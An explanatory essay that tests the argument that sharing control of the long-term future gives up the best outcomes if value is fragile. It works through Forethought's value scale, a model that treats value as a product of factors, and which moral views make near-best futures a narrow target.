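# Does sharing control of the future rule out the best outcomes if value is fragile?

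## The argument and the terms it uses

People have usually defended sharing power because it is fair or because it guards against tyranny. A more recent debate in ethics and decision theory is only about how sharing power affects the value of the long-term future. If a *single controller*, meaning one person or one group with the same values, decides everything, the result might be close to the best possible future or might waste almost all of its value. Under *pluralistic control*, many *powerholders*, people or groups with different values, each have a real share in deciding what happens. This will probably produce neither extreme. The worry is that if the best futures are very hard to reach and far better than all the rest, a reliably middling outcome would lose most of the value the future could have had.

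The choice matters only if someone could hold that much power. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes how a few people with a huge AI workforce could seize power over existing institutions, or amass enough wealth to make them obsolete. *The value of moral diversity*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds less extreme routes, such as automation that moves wealth from workers to the owners of capital, or one country coming to dominate the rest. AI matters here as a means to power, and the argument would be the same if a single controller gained power another way.

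### Four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Near-best futures are a narrow target: of all the ways things could go, very few come close to the best.
2. Only deliberate, unified steering hits a narrow target.
3. Pluralistic control prevents deliberate, unified steering.
4. A good single controller could supply it.

So pluralistic control gives up the greatest gains on offer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that value is fragile, meaning that a small error in the values guiding the future would lose most of its potential worth. He was concerned with AI, and argued that unless something that inherits human morals in detail shapes the future, it "will contain almost nothing of worth". In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to people, whose values also differ. If small differences in values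 lose most of the future's worth once somebody optimises hard enough, then each person has reason to distrust anyone else who might control the future. They also have reason to distrust their own later self, whose values may have changed after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith presents this conclusion as where some common assumptions lead if nothing softens them, without endorsing it, and is clear that Yudkowsky does not draw it either.

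Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) addresses the practical question of whether to grab as much power as possible if the target is narrow and other people will not come to hold the right values. Its answer is mostly no. Someone who starts with a billionth of all power and multiplies it a hundredfold over a lifetime still secures less than a millionth of the value that total control would have given them. If instead many different beings would come to agree on what is good under the right conditions, the future is worth far more to begin with, and a life spent making it safer or better plausibly achieves more than that. This is a fair reply to an ordinary person choosing a career, but a much weaker one to the four premises, because a would-be single controller would start with far more than a billionth of all power.

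The premise about steering claims both that hitting a narrow target takes deliberate effort and that this effort must be unified, and the two claims need different support. Very few ways of shaping metal make a machine that flies, as Forethought points out, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. Wings also evolved in animals, more than once, without anyone aiming for them. So, barring an extraordinary coincidence, hitting a narrow target requires some process that selects for it, and deliberate effort is the most likely one. None of this shows that the effort has to be *unified*, since rival firms build aircraft. Forethought compares the search for a near-best future to a voyage to an uninhabited island. It helps that the ship can send out small boats, because then not everyone aboard has to arrive. Similarly, a minority of powerholders might be enough if they aim well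 and can bargain with the others.

The premise that a good single controller *could* achieve the best outcomes is nearly impossible to deny. Somebody with exactly the right values, the wish to act on them and the competence to do so would presumably get close. Comparing this with pluralistic control also requires knowing how likely the controller is to be such a person. The more fragile value is, the fewer sets of values lead to the best outcomes, and the smaller the share of possible controllers who would achieve them. This problem would go away if anyone with enough time and good advice would work out what is valuable and come to want it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* believed this even of a global dictator. But if reflection would do that for a dictator, it should do the same for a thousand powerholders. They would then agree on what to aim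 for, which would remove much of the support for the premise that pluralistic control prevents unified steering.

### Measuring how well the future goes

Terms like "near-best" and "the greatest gains" need a scale of value. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) uses one on which extinction has the value 0, a *best feasible future* has the value 1, and futures worse than extinction have negative values. Extinction here means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. A best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of possible futures, ranked from worst to best and weighted by the probability that a well-informed observer would give each one.

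Extinction has value 0 and a best feasible future has value 1. The value of a future F in between is the probability p at which getting F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that gives a best feasible future with probability p and extinction with probability 1 − p. A future worth 0.5 is therefore as good as a 50–50 gamble between a best feasible future and extinction. If that gamble is better than F, then F is worth less than 0.5.

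The ranking concerns which prospects are better, not which ones any particular person prefers. It has to meet John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's four conditions for expected utility. It must compare every pair of prospects and contain no cycles. It must also be continuous, meaning that if one prospect is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the first and the third is exactly as good as the second. Finally, mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, must leave their order unchanged. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, grants that a moral view can break these conditions without being obviously unreasonable, for instance by treating some pairs of futures as incomparable. The scale does not apply to such a view. An evaluator who is risk-averse in the sense discussed later violates the mixing condition.

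A *near-best future* has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a *mostly-great future* has at least 50%. By definition, only about one future in ten thousand is at least as good as a best feasible future, but near-best futures could still be common, because many others could be worth 95% as much. Whether near-best futures are rare depends on what makes a future valuable. One reason to think they are rare is that a future may have to get many separate things right, and failing at any one of them would lose most of the value.

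If a future is worth 0.4, a gamble with more than a 40% chance of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise, would be a better prospect. That future could still be a wonderful place to live, full of free and happy people, because these numbers don't measure pleasantness. Forethought admits that one implication is hard to accept. If near-best futures are a narrow target, one should hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction over the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. MacAskill distinguishes hoping for such a gamble from choosing it, since one can judge that it has more value and still think it very wrong to take that risk on behalf of everyone else.

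Every number on the scale is also relative to some moral view. Moral realists, who believe there are objective facts about value, can speak of the correct view and of a controller who is good by that view. MacAskill suggests that antirealists can instead read "the correct view" as the preferences one would have after an ideal process of reflection. The four premises still make sense on this reading, although "a good single controller" then means something closer to "a controller whose considered values match mine".

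### Rarity and expected value

The *expected value* of an arrangement is the average value of the outcomes it might lead to, weighted by their probability. MacAskill uses it to show how much is at stake near the top of the scale. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and that the future, if it survives, is worth 0.1 on average. The expected value is then 0.08. Removing every risk of extinction would raise it to 0.10. Making every surviving future a best feasible one, worth 1, would raise it to 0.80, which is 36 times the gain from removing extinction risk. On numbers like these, it matters a great deal whether pluralistic control rules out the best futures.

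But "gives up the greatest gains" can mean either that pluralistic control makes a near-best outcome impossible or rare, or that it lowers the expected value of the future. People infer the second claim from the first, but it doesn't follow.

Suppose pluralistic control is certain to lead to a future worth 0.3, while a single controller has a 20% chance of reaching the best feasible future, worth 1, and otherwise produces one worth 0.05. Pluralistic control then never reaches a near-best future, but its expected value of 0.3 is higher than the controller's, which is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. If the controller's chance of success is 30% instead, its expected value rises to 0.335 and exceeds that of pluralistic control. The two arrangements are equal at a chance of about 26%. Pluralistic control misses the near-best futures in every case, so evidence that it does so can't settle which arrangement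 is better.

Forethought has a toy model that gives a less contrived case in which one of the two claims can be true while the other is false. The model has three types of powerholder. The first wants to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds, which is the correct aim in the model. The second wants distant resources just as much, but for other purposes, and the same resources cannot serve both aims at once. The third cares mainly about what happens nearby. The resources of space are auctioned, and the first two types buy the distant ones, which are nearly all of them. The value of the future is the share of resources that goes to the first type.

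Suppose each of those two types makes up one person in 10,000, the rate Forethought uses for illustration. A single controller drawn at random then has a 0.01% chance of producing a near-best future, and the expected value is 0.0001. With 10,000 powerholders, the formula gives an expected value of about 0.43 and a near-best outcome about 23% of the time, mostly because the group happens to include someone with the right aim and no rival. With a million powerholders, chance has little effect. The two camps are almost equal in size, the future is worth very close to 0.5, and near-best outcomes almost never occur. Going from 10,000 powerholders to a million therefore nearly eliminates the chance of a near-best future but slightly raises the expected value.

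The model favors pluralistic control in one respect, because it draws the controller at random, while a defender of the four premises has a good controller in mind. It also assumes that most people will sell their claims to distant galaxies cheaply. Neither assumption affects the logical point that sharing power could make near-best futures rare without making the future worse on average.

A threshold can also mislead by ignoring improvements that fall below it. On this scale, going from 0.10 to 0.20 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55 or from 0.90 to 1, but a count of near-best futures leaves out the first two. Those are the kind of improvement that sharing power is most likely to bring.

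### Four ways to arrange power

The term "pluralistic control", which the argument contrasts with a single controller, covers at least three quite different arrangements. The argument does not distinguish between them, though its premise that pluralistic control prevents unified steering may hold for one and fail for another.

A *single controller* is a person or group with one shared set of values. A committee whose members want the same future is a single controller, but two rivals forced to share power are not. The number of people in charge can therefore be a poor guide to whether there is a single controller. Forethought notes that people who seize power together, such as colleagues at one AI company, would probably resemble each other far more than people picked at random do.

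Under *divided resources*, each powerholder alone decides what happens within their own share. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) lists some unsettled questions about how to divide space: whether everyone should get an equal part, whether future generations or digital people should get one, and what to do about people who have no interest in owning a distant star system. The division may well follow "seizers keepers", where whoever arrives first keeps the resources indefinitely. Under any of these rules, nobody controls the whole, but each owner can control their share as precisely as a dictator could. Any loss therefore depends on how much of the total belongs to owners who aim at the best outcomes, and on whether those owners can trade for more.

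*Joint decisions*, such as a vote or a bargain that binds everyone, produce a single policy for the whole, so steering is about as unified as it can get. The doubt is whether that policy aims at the right things. Forethought warns that a majority could ban goods that it cares little about but a minority values enormously. Nobody anywhere would then be allowed to produce them, whereas under divided resources the minority could have used its own share to do so. Much depends on the procedure. Some procedures collect what people want and others collect their best judgments about what is right, but a vote in which people mainly signal loyalty to their own side does neither well.

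Finally, in *unsteered competition*, rivalry and selection explain where the future goes better than anyone's decisions do. The premise about pluralistic control looks strongest in this case, although differing values are not the cause of the problem. Forethought observes that even if nearly everyone held the same moral view, society could still collectively fail to bring about what they all wanted. A single controller would fix this, but so would a binding agreement among the competitors, which would leave power shared. Carlsmith warns that the absence of a dictator is not reassuring in itself, since agents devoted to making staples, thumbtacks and other office supplies could fight and trade among themselves without one. Those who care about something good need at least enough power to protect it, but Carlsmith does not think they need all of it.

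Real arrangements could mix these. A treaty might hand out some star systems as private property, place others under common government and leave the rest as nature reserves. The powerholders would have to decide on the treaty jointly before any of them owned property they could control alone.

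## Whether near-best futures are a narrow target

The case against pluralistic control depends on the premise that near-best futures are a narrow target. If a wide range of futures were nearly as good as the best, powerholders with different values could miss any particular one and lose very little. Yudkowsky defended a similar premise by imagining minds that lack just one human value. In the Forethought paper *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill start from the mistakes that even a happy and wealthy society could make, then ask which moral views imply that a near-best future is hard to reach.

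### The thesis that value is fragile

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky warns that a future would be worth almost nothing if it were cut off from human morals or "metamorals", roughly the standards by which people judge and revise their morals.

A mind could have nearly every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. With enough power to rearrange everything within its reach, it would find one highly optimised experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might know which feelings people enjoy most, but lack the idea that those feelings should be about something real. It would feel as though it had made an important discovery or helped a friend without having done either. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky is unsure whether such a mind is possible.

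Yudkowsky claims only that more than one omission would do this much damage, not that every omission would. A missing value also wouldn't re-emerge on its own. Human boredom, for example, which makes people want a steady trickle of novelty, is a peculiar product of evolution. Most possible agents that pursue a goal would explore for as long as exploring was useful and then repeat the best option they had found.

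One objection is that a future shaped by the values of other evolved creatures would surely be worth something. Suppose humans died out and the descendants of octopuses built a civilisation with art and science. Natural selection tends to produce animals with something like pleasure and pain. Many people would much prefer this future to an empty universe. Anyone who says it would be worthless has to explain where in our own ancestry value begins, since chimpanzees and *Homo erectus* also differ from us by degrees.

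This is a good objection to the words "almost nothing", but it does less to weaken the premise that near-best futures are a narrow target, because an octopus civilisation could contain a great deal of value and still fall far below half of what was possible. Yudkowsky is also happy with a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures no human could understand, provided that it grew out of human values. A bigger limitation is that the examples concern minds that lack something nearly all people have, such as boredom, which every human powerholder feels. They don't show whether the differences between two people's values would lose as much value.

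The boredom example also depends on a contested moral judgment. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill that came out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, shows that most theories of population ethics favor endless repetition. If every life in a world of varied, excellent lives were raised to the level of the best one, some people would be better off and nobody would be worse off. A world with the same number of identical copies of that best life has the same levels of wellbeing as this improved world. Most theories therefore count those two worlds as equally good, which makes the world of copies better than the original varied world. MacAskill takes this as a reason to give variety some value of its own. *The Reified Referent*, a critique of that idea, repeats Elliott Thornley's objection that nobody in the varied world benefits from the variety. MacAskill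 replies that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not what is good for each person in it. If Thornley is right, replaying one perfect experience forever could be close to the best feasible future, and a mind without boredom would have lost nothing that matters.

### Common-sense utopia and its possible flaws

Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky says about strange minds and still expect an ordinary prosperous human future to be close to the best. Forethought calls one such future *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it if they choose, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature on Earth has recovered, science continues without endangering anyone, and animals and artificial beings suffer very little.

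Many people would call this future at least mostly great, because they think what matters is whether people get to live the lives they want. Forethought calls this view *easygoing liberalism*. MacAskill and Moorhouse also find it appealing. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), they say their intuitions strongly favor a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of a truly best future with extinction otherwise. They think those intuitions are mistaken, because common-sense utopia could still get something very important wrong.

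A future society could be far too small. On the total view in population ethics, which adds up everybody's wellbeing, a galaxy of flourishing lives could be billions of times better than a society confined to one solar system. The people in the smaller society would have no reason to notice, since a larger population wouldn't make any of them better off. But growth could be bad on a critical-level view, which counts only wellbeing above some positive threshold and subtracts any shortfall below it. On that view, a huge population of mildly happy beings could have negative value.

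Digital beings, if there are any, will probably far outnumber biological ones. If people own them as they now own software, these beings might have much worse lives than they could have had, or die in enormous numbers when people switch them off. Owning them may be wrong even if they enjoy their work. If they are given full rights instead, a fast-growing digital population would soon hold most of the votes, and if there is something distinctively important about human values, almost everything worthwhile could be lost.

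Philosophers also disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists say it is good experiences, preference-satisfactionists say it is getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge and friendship. The disagreement hardly matters in practice today, because money, health and education help on any of these accounts. But it would matter to a civilisation that could design new kinds of minds. It could fill space with machines that feel permanent bliss but know nothing and love nobody, which might be the best use of the resources if hedonism is true and almost a total waste if an objective-list theory is true.

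Space raises the same difficulty on the largest scale, because nearly all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. On some environmentalist and suffering-focused views, settling other stars would be a catastrophe however people divided them up, and most of the cosmos should stay a nature preserve. For anyone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than a barren rock, keeping the preserve would mean losing most of the value that could be achieved.

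These examples show that no choice is safe on every reasonable view, but the premise requires more than that. A hedonist and an objective-list theorist can disagree completely about the best future even if each has a target that is easy to hit. The target is narrow on a given view only if the people in charge are also likely to get some of these questions wrong by that view's standards. Forethought gives several reasons to expect this. Decision-makers may reach the wrong moral conclusions, or reach the right ones and not care enough to act on them. They may believe something false because it is convenient, for instance that digital beings are mere tools. Even if some people have the right beliefs and motives, a majority may overrule them.

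History gives some support to the idea that near-best futures are a narrow target. Since the rise of agriculture, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished people with great cruelty, and often even the victims did not see these arrangements as wrong. Tens of billions of farmed animals now live in misery each year, and Forethought thinks their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. People who reject that judgment usually see a different catastrophe, such as the more than 70 million abortions a year or the millions of children who die of preventable diseases.

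But the past doesn't settle whether abundance will fix such problems. Someone who is content apart from chronic pain may be far from an ideal life today and very close to one once cured. The flaws in common-sense utopia are therefore better evidence than the historical ones, since more wealth would not remove them. Forethought also suspects that people tend to expect whatever is just within reach to provide nearly everything, but still find much to improve once they have it.

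### Value as a product of factors

How can one flaw spoil a future that is excellent in every other way? Forethought offers a simple model in which the value of the future is a product:

V = X₁ × X₂ × … × X_N

Each X is the future's score on one issue, such as population size or the treatment of digital beings. The scores are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One terrible score is enough to make the product low. In Forethought's example, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.021.

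The score on each issue averages one half, and the scores are independent, so the mean of the product of N scores is 2^−N. With five issues, the mean is about 0.03, three quarters of futures score below 0.034, and the future at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures score more than half as high as that.

Forethought uses the 99.9th percentile in this example, although it defines a best feasible future by the 99.99th. With the stricter benchmark, the top figure rises to 0.64 and the share of mostly-great futures falls to about 0.6%. Applying the model to smaller numbers of factors (N), always with the 99.99th percentile as the benchmark, shows how much the results depend on N.

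| Number of factors | Mean of the product | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 4.5% |
| 4 | 0.063 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.6% |

The target is narrow with five factors but hardly narrow with two. In this model, then, whether the premise holds depends on how many independent issues there are on which a bad score would be ruinous. Forethought lists more than a dozen candidates, but some overlap, and few people will think a bad score on every one of them would be ruinous.

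There is some reason to think that value is multiplicative. On the total view, the value of a future is the number of beings multiplied by their average wellbeing, so a future that does badly on either number is worth little. Individual wealth is also spread roughly as a product of many factors would be. Forethought compares the future to a single person's life. Somebody with good relationships, work and money who suffers from severe depression is only one problem away from an excellent life, but their wellbeing may be much closer to an average person's than to what it would be without the depression. This is persuasive for depression, which spoils the enjoyment of everything else, but less so for a problem such as a dull job.

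If value depends on a very large number of factors, its fragility is hard to use as an argument for a single controller. In a comment on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, Carl Shulman pointed out that if value is extremely fragile, many factors will still be wrong after any improvement people manage to make. MacAskill agreed that this would be true with a hundred factors, but not with five. A single controller would face the same problem. With a hundred factors, a controller who got ninety exactly right and scored at random on the other ten could expect only about a thousandth of the possible value.

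### Which moral views are fussy

The product model assumes a structure for value instead of deriving one from any moral theory. Forethought's other approach is to ask how demanding each main type of moral view is. This approach uses the likely futures, meaning those in which humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. A view is *fussy* if fewer than about 1% of these futures are mostly great by its standards, and *easygoing* if many are. By this measure, the five-factor model is fussy when the benchmark is the 99.99th percentile, but falls just short of fussy when it is the 99.9th.

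The definition leaves out deliberate efforts to do what is best, so people might still be likely to reach a near-best future even if a fussy view is correct, just as engineers reliably build aircraft.

On a *linear view*, the most value a civilisation could achieve grows in proportion to its resources, without limit. Total utilitarianism is the standard example. Each region of space contributes to the total independently of what happens in the others. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future. A mostly-great future therefore requires using most of the resources that exist. *The case for trying to make good futures better* points out that using only half of space well loses as much expected value as a one-in-two chance of extinction.

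They must also use those resources for the right thing. Forethought argues that the value obtainable from a given amount of matter and energy probably has a fat-tailed distribution, meaning that a few uses are far better than nearly all the others. Some of its evidence is thin. It cites Bertrand Russell's claim that he would have given up the rest of life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, but suspects this is hyperbole. It also cites a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but people's memories of their own lives are weak evidence about the best uses of a galaxy's resources.

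The better argument is about the number of possibilities. On a linear view, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and a best future consists of as many copies of it as possible. The arrangement might be as large as a planet that lasts for ages or as small as a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Future people could build so many different things that it would be surprising if a large share were at least half as valuable, per unit of resources, as the best. Uncertainty about whether the distribution of value is fat-tailed doesn't weaken this argument much, because someone who merely suspects that it is should still have fat-tailed expectations.

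A view could also be superlinear, meaning that doubling the resources more than doubles the achievable value. Forethought sets such views aside as implausible and even fussier, since they would favor accepting a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly faster.

**Views with a limit on the value of the universe.** On linear views, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people doubt that the gamble is better, which is one motive for *bounded* views, on which there is an upper limit to how good things can get.

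Suppose first that the limit applies to the universe as a whole. The universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe, and may contain a vast number of other civilisations. Let W be the goodness of everything elsewhere, and let f be the bounded function that turns total goodness into value. If humanity adds an amount d, it raises the value of the universe by f(W + d) − f(W). Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so this is close to f′(W) × d, where f′(W) is the slope of the curve at W. If D is the most that humanity could add, a best feasible future raises the value by about f′(W) × D. The slope cancels when we divide the first amount by the second, so our future is worth about d/D on a scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. However flat the curve is, half of the achievable goods still gives about half of the achievable value,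 as on a linear view, and the target is just as narrow.

The saturation view, which values variety for its own sake, probably belongs here. It has an upper limit, and each further near-copy of an experience adds less value than the one before. But MacAskill's preferred version is roughly linear until the near-copies become very numerous, and it covers everything in the universe. In a simplified version with nine types of experience, a world full of copies of one type can never be worth more than 6, while a varied world can approach 9. On this view, a near-best future would need great variety, which people with different values might well supply without intending to.

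**Views with a limit on humanity's contribution.** A view could instead exclude the rest of the universe and limit the value of the difference humanity makes. If that limit is low enough for a common-sense utopia to achieve most of the possible value, scale no longer matters much.

Such views have an odd consequence, whether or not they are easygoing. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the rest of the universe is worth 0 or 10, and an act would add 11 in the first case and subtract 9 in the second. The universe has equal chances of ending up at 11 or 1 with the act, and at 10 or 0 without it, so the act gives it better prospects. But the difference the act makes is a gamble between a gain of 11 and a loss of 9, and on a view with a low limit on gains, doing nothing can be better. Decision theorists call this a violation of stochastic dominance.

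Whether the view is easygoing depends on how it combines good and bad things. Let g be the amount of good in a future and b the amount of bad, measured so that one unit of each would balance at small scales, and let v be a function that levels off towards its upper limit. The future's value is v(g) + v(−b) under *separate aggregation* and v(g − b) under *joint aggregation*.

For example, suppose v(x) = x/(1 + x) for positive amounts and v(−x) = −v(x) for negative ones. A future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad is worth 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, on separate aggregation, and 9/10 on joint aggregation. A future with 5 units of good and nothing bad is worth 5/6, or about 0.83, on both. The second future is therefore much better than the first on separate aggregation but slightly worse on joint aggregation.

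If separate aggregation is applied to the whole reachable universe of about 10²² stars, a single bad star system is enough to stop the future from being mostly great. Common-sense utopia, around a single star, is supposed to be at least halfway to the upper limit on goods. If bad things count as heavily as good ones, then a single star system full of bad things must be at least halfway to the lower limit. If every other star supports a perfect society, the goods are worth almost exactly 1, but the bads take away at least a half. If suffering counts for more than happiness, even less would be enough. So this view is also fussy, although it is fussy about terrible things, which must be almost completely absent.

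One could avoid this problem by raising the limit on the value of goods until a single bad star system hardly mattered. But common-sense utopia would then be far below the limit, and the view would be roughly linear again.

Joint aggregation does give an easygoing view, since a future with a lot of bad in it can be mostly great as long as the good far outweighs the bad. Forethought's main objection is what it calls *scale-tipping*. Suppose a future contains a million galaxies of misery and just enough galaxies of happiness to balance them exactly. On joint aggregation, this future is worth 0, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star makes the whole future mostly great, although almost nothing about it has changed.

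In the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, a reader who posts as OscarD suggested avoiding scale-tipping by multiplying people's average wellbeing by a function of their number that levels off. One more happy star system then barely changes either figure. MacAskill accepted that this avoids scale-tipping and replied that the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a view of this kind. However, the view still has to concern only humanity's contribution, and near-term extinction would probably have a very positive expected value on it. This is because a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of a wonderful one if there is a low limit on how good the future can be and none on how bad. Adding a limit on how bad it can be removes that problem, but once a world is already near that limit, risking any amount of additional suffering for a modest improvement can seem worthwhile.

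Forethought concludes that easygoing views are few and unattractive. Its survey does show that the target can be narrow even if there is a limit to how good things can get, which is surprising and important. But the argument proceeds by elimination, and the remaining views have serious problems too. Preferring a 0.001% chance of a near-best future to common-sense utopia is at least as hard to accept as scale-tipping. Someone who is more confident that common-sense utopia would be close to ideal than of any principle about aggregation could reasonably conclude that none of these formulas is right.

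### Objections to the premise

The product model treats the factors as independent, which they surely aren't. The same people and institutions would settle many of these questions, and a society that thinks carefully about digital beings is more likely to think carefully about population ethics. If five factors were perfectly correlated, so that each future got the same score on all of them, the mean would rise from 1/32 to 1/6, with the average score on each factor unchanged. About 13% of futures would be mostly great, instead of 0.6%.

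In *How to Make the Future Better*, written for Forethought, MacAskill notes that this could favor a single controller. One person who makes every important decision might get them all right, whereas many separate decision-makers will almost certainly get some right and others wrong. On the numbers above, a controller with perfectly correlated scores could do a quarter worse on every factor and still have a higher mean, about 0.04 against 0.03. MacAskill finds the argument intriguing but urges caution because centralized power has had a terrible record so far.

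This argument is the product model's best support for the case against sharing power, but it depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that a person's judgment is about equally good on unrelated questions. Someone can easily be right about digital beings and badly wrong about population size. The second is that sharing power means giving each question to a different, independent decision-maker. A society without a dictator would also have correlated scores if its members debated all the questions together or relied on the same good advice.

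Multiplying the scores also means that a high score on one factor can't make up for a low score on another. If the future's value were the average of the five scores instead of their product, about 62% of futures would be mostly great. Whether one factor can compensate for another presumably depends on the pair. If the total view is right, no amount of happiness per person makes up for having almost nobody around. But a future with somewhat less diversity and somewhat more autonomy may be about as good as one with somewhat more diversity and somewhat less autonomy, and each such trade-off widens the target.

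The model also assumes that no score falls below zero, so no future is worse than extinction. Real futures could be worse, for example if people created enormous numbers of suffering digital beings, and a larger population would then add to the harm. The model can't simply allow negative scores, because it multiplies scores together and two negative ones would give a positive result. Accounting for futures worse than extinction lowers the average value without making near-best futures any more common. It also makes avoiding the worst outcomes more important, possibly more important than reaching the best ones.

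The scale also works only for views that rank every pair of prospects, which Forethought calls "a very substantive assumption". Suppose a contemplative civilisation and an adventurous one are good in such different ways that neither is better and they aren't equal either. Then there may be a great many futures that nothing else surpasses, and no single best future to compare the others with. Someone who thinks most great futures are incomparable in this way can agree that each is rare and still deny that people have to aim at one in particular.

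Measuring value by gambles has a similar effect on the numbers. Someone who would give up common-sense utopia for a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction only if the best future had at least a 95% chance gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.95. They might demand those odds because they think common-sense utopia is nearly perfect, or because they think risking extinction is terrible. The value is the same either way, but it describes how good common-sense utopia is mainly in the first case.

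The top of the scale, where the 99.99th percentile future is worth 1, may also be set too low. OscarD asked whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures. In the five-factor model, a perfect future would score 1 and the 99.99th percentile 0.64, so a perfect future would be worth about 1.56 on this scale. If value is fat-tailed, the gap could be far larger. The target would then be even narrower, and a rule that counts every best feasible future as 1 would understate the value of the very best outcomes.

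A more radical objection is that there is no fixed target. *Optimization and its Discontents*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, argues that value comes from people working out in their own lives what is worth caring about, and that nobody can write this knowledge down and compute with it. It criticises MacAskill's saturation view for mapping all possible experiences to score them. If this is right, near-best futures could still be rare, because many ways of working things out might end badly, but a controller who decided everything in advance would be badly placed to find them.

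In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse worries that describing futures as fractions of the best can make them sound barren, when even a future with a hundred-thousandth of the possible value could contain far more good than humanity has achieved so far. Moorhouse also grants that some coherent views make a great future easier to reach, such as wanting one's own part of the universe to go well and the rest to contain nothing morally repugnant. Moorhouse thinks such views may be less tenable than they first appear, but "not totally doomed".

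### Where the premise holds

Near-best futures are a narrow target on linear views, and on bounded views that cover the whole universe. On these views, a mostly-great future requires most of the available resources to go to uses close to the best. Sharing power could prevent this, because powerholders with different values will want to use the same galaxies in different ways.

Near-best futures are also a narrow target on views that set a low limit on how much value humanity can contribute and count goods and bads separately, but these views require something quite different of people. One flourishing solar system supplies much of the good, but a near-best future also requires that almost nobody anywhere creates anything terrible. Powerholders could meet this requirement by agreeing on a few prohibitions and enforcing them, even if they disagreed about nearly everything else. A single controller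 would meet it only by wanting the same prohibitions, so the narrowness of the target is not by itself a reason to prefer a single controller.

The premise that near-best futures are a narrow target is false on easygoing liberalism and on low-limit views that add goods and bads together. On these views, prosperity and freedom would achieve most of the value of the best feasible future, and a dictator with perfect values could achieve little more than a decent shared arrangement would. On views that treat many excellent futures as incomparable, the premise as stated has no definite meaning.

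## How often a single controller would hit the target

A single controller could put most of the resources in space to nearly their best use, as linear views require, but only if it wanted almost exactly the right thing.

Suppose a share s of the people who might take control would bring about a best feasible future, worth 1, and the others would produce futures worth m on average. Giving control to one of them at random has an expected value of s + (1 − s)m. If half would bring about a best future and the others would average 0.2, the expected value is 0.6. If value is so fragile that only one in a hundred would bring about a best future and the others would average 0.01, it is about 0.02. Fragility makes a good controller more valuable relative to the others, but also much harder to find. It may also lower the expected value of sharing power, so this calculation doesn't settle which arrangement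 is better.

### Small differences between people

Yudkowsky's examples of strange minds left open whether ordinary people's values differ enough to matter, but Carlsmith gives some examples that suggest they do. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content for the universe to repeat the best experience forever, or for people to live blissfully inside machines with no contact with reality. If they still thought so after careful reflection, the future they would choose would be nearly worthless by Yudkowsky's standards. People with much more in common can also want very different futures. A classical utilitarian with total control would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, might prefer it empty. Even classical utilitarians could disagree about which kind of pleasure is best.

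This worry depends on two separate claims. *Value fragility* is the claim that if two sets of values differ slightly, pursuing either one to the extreme leads to a future that is nearly worthless by the standards of the other. *Non-convergent reflection* is the claim that people who start with slightly different desires and convictions will still have somewhat different values after thinking everything through.

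Both claims must be true for ordinary differences between people to mean that almost anyone in control would waste most of what the future could be worth. If value is fragile but reflection brings a wide range of people to the same values, any of those people could safely take control. If reflection leaves people with different values but value isn't fragile, they would all be fairly happy with one another's futures.

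The usual argument for fragility is *extremal Goodhart*, a version of Goodhart's law. That law says a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. Two sets of values can agree closely about ordinary options, but a controller with advanced technology chooses from a vastly larger range, where they may not agree. If they don't, the best option by one set of values is no better than a random one by the other, and a random arrangement of matter is worth about nothing. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of the map and end up on opposite sides of it. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that stealing from the poor is wrong. Alexander suggests that at the extremes, utilitarians would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and believers would spend all their time singing hymns inside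 giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

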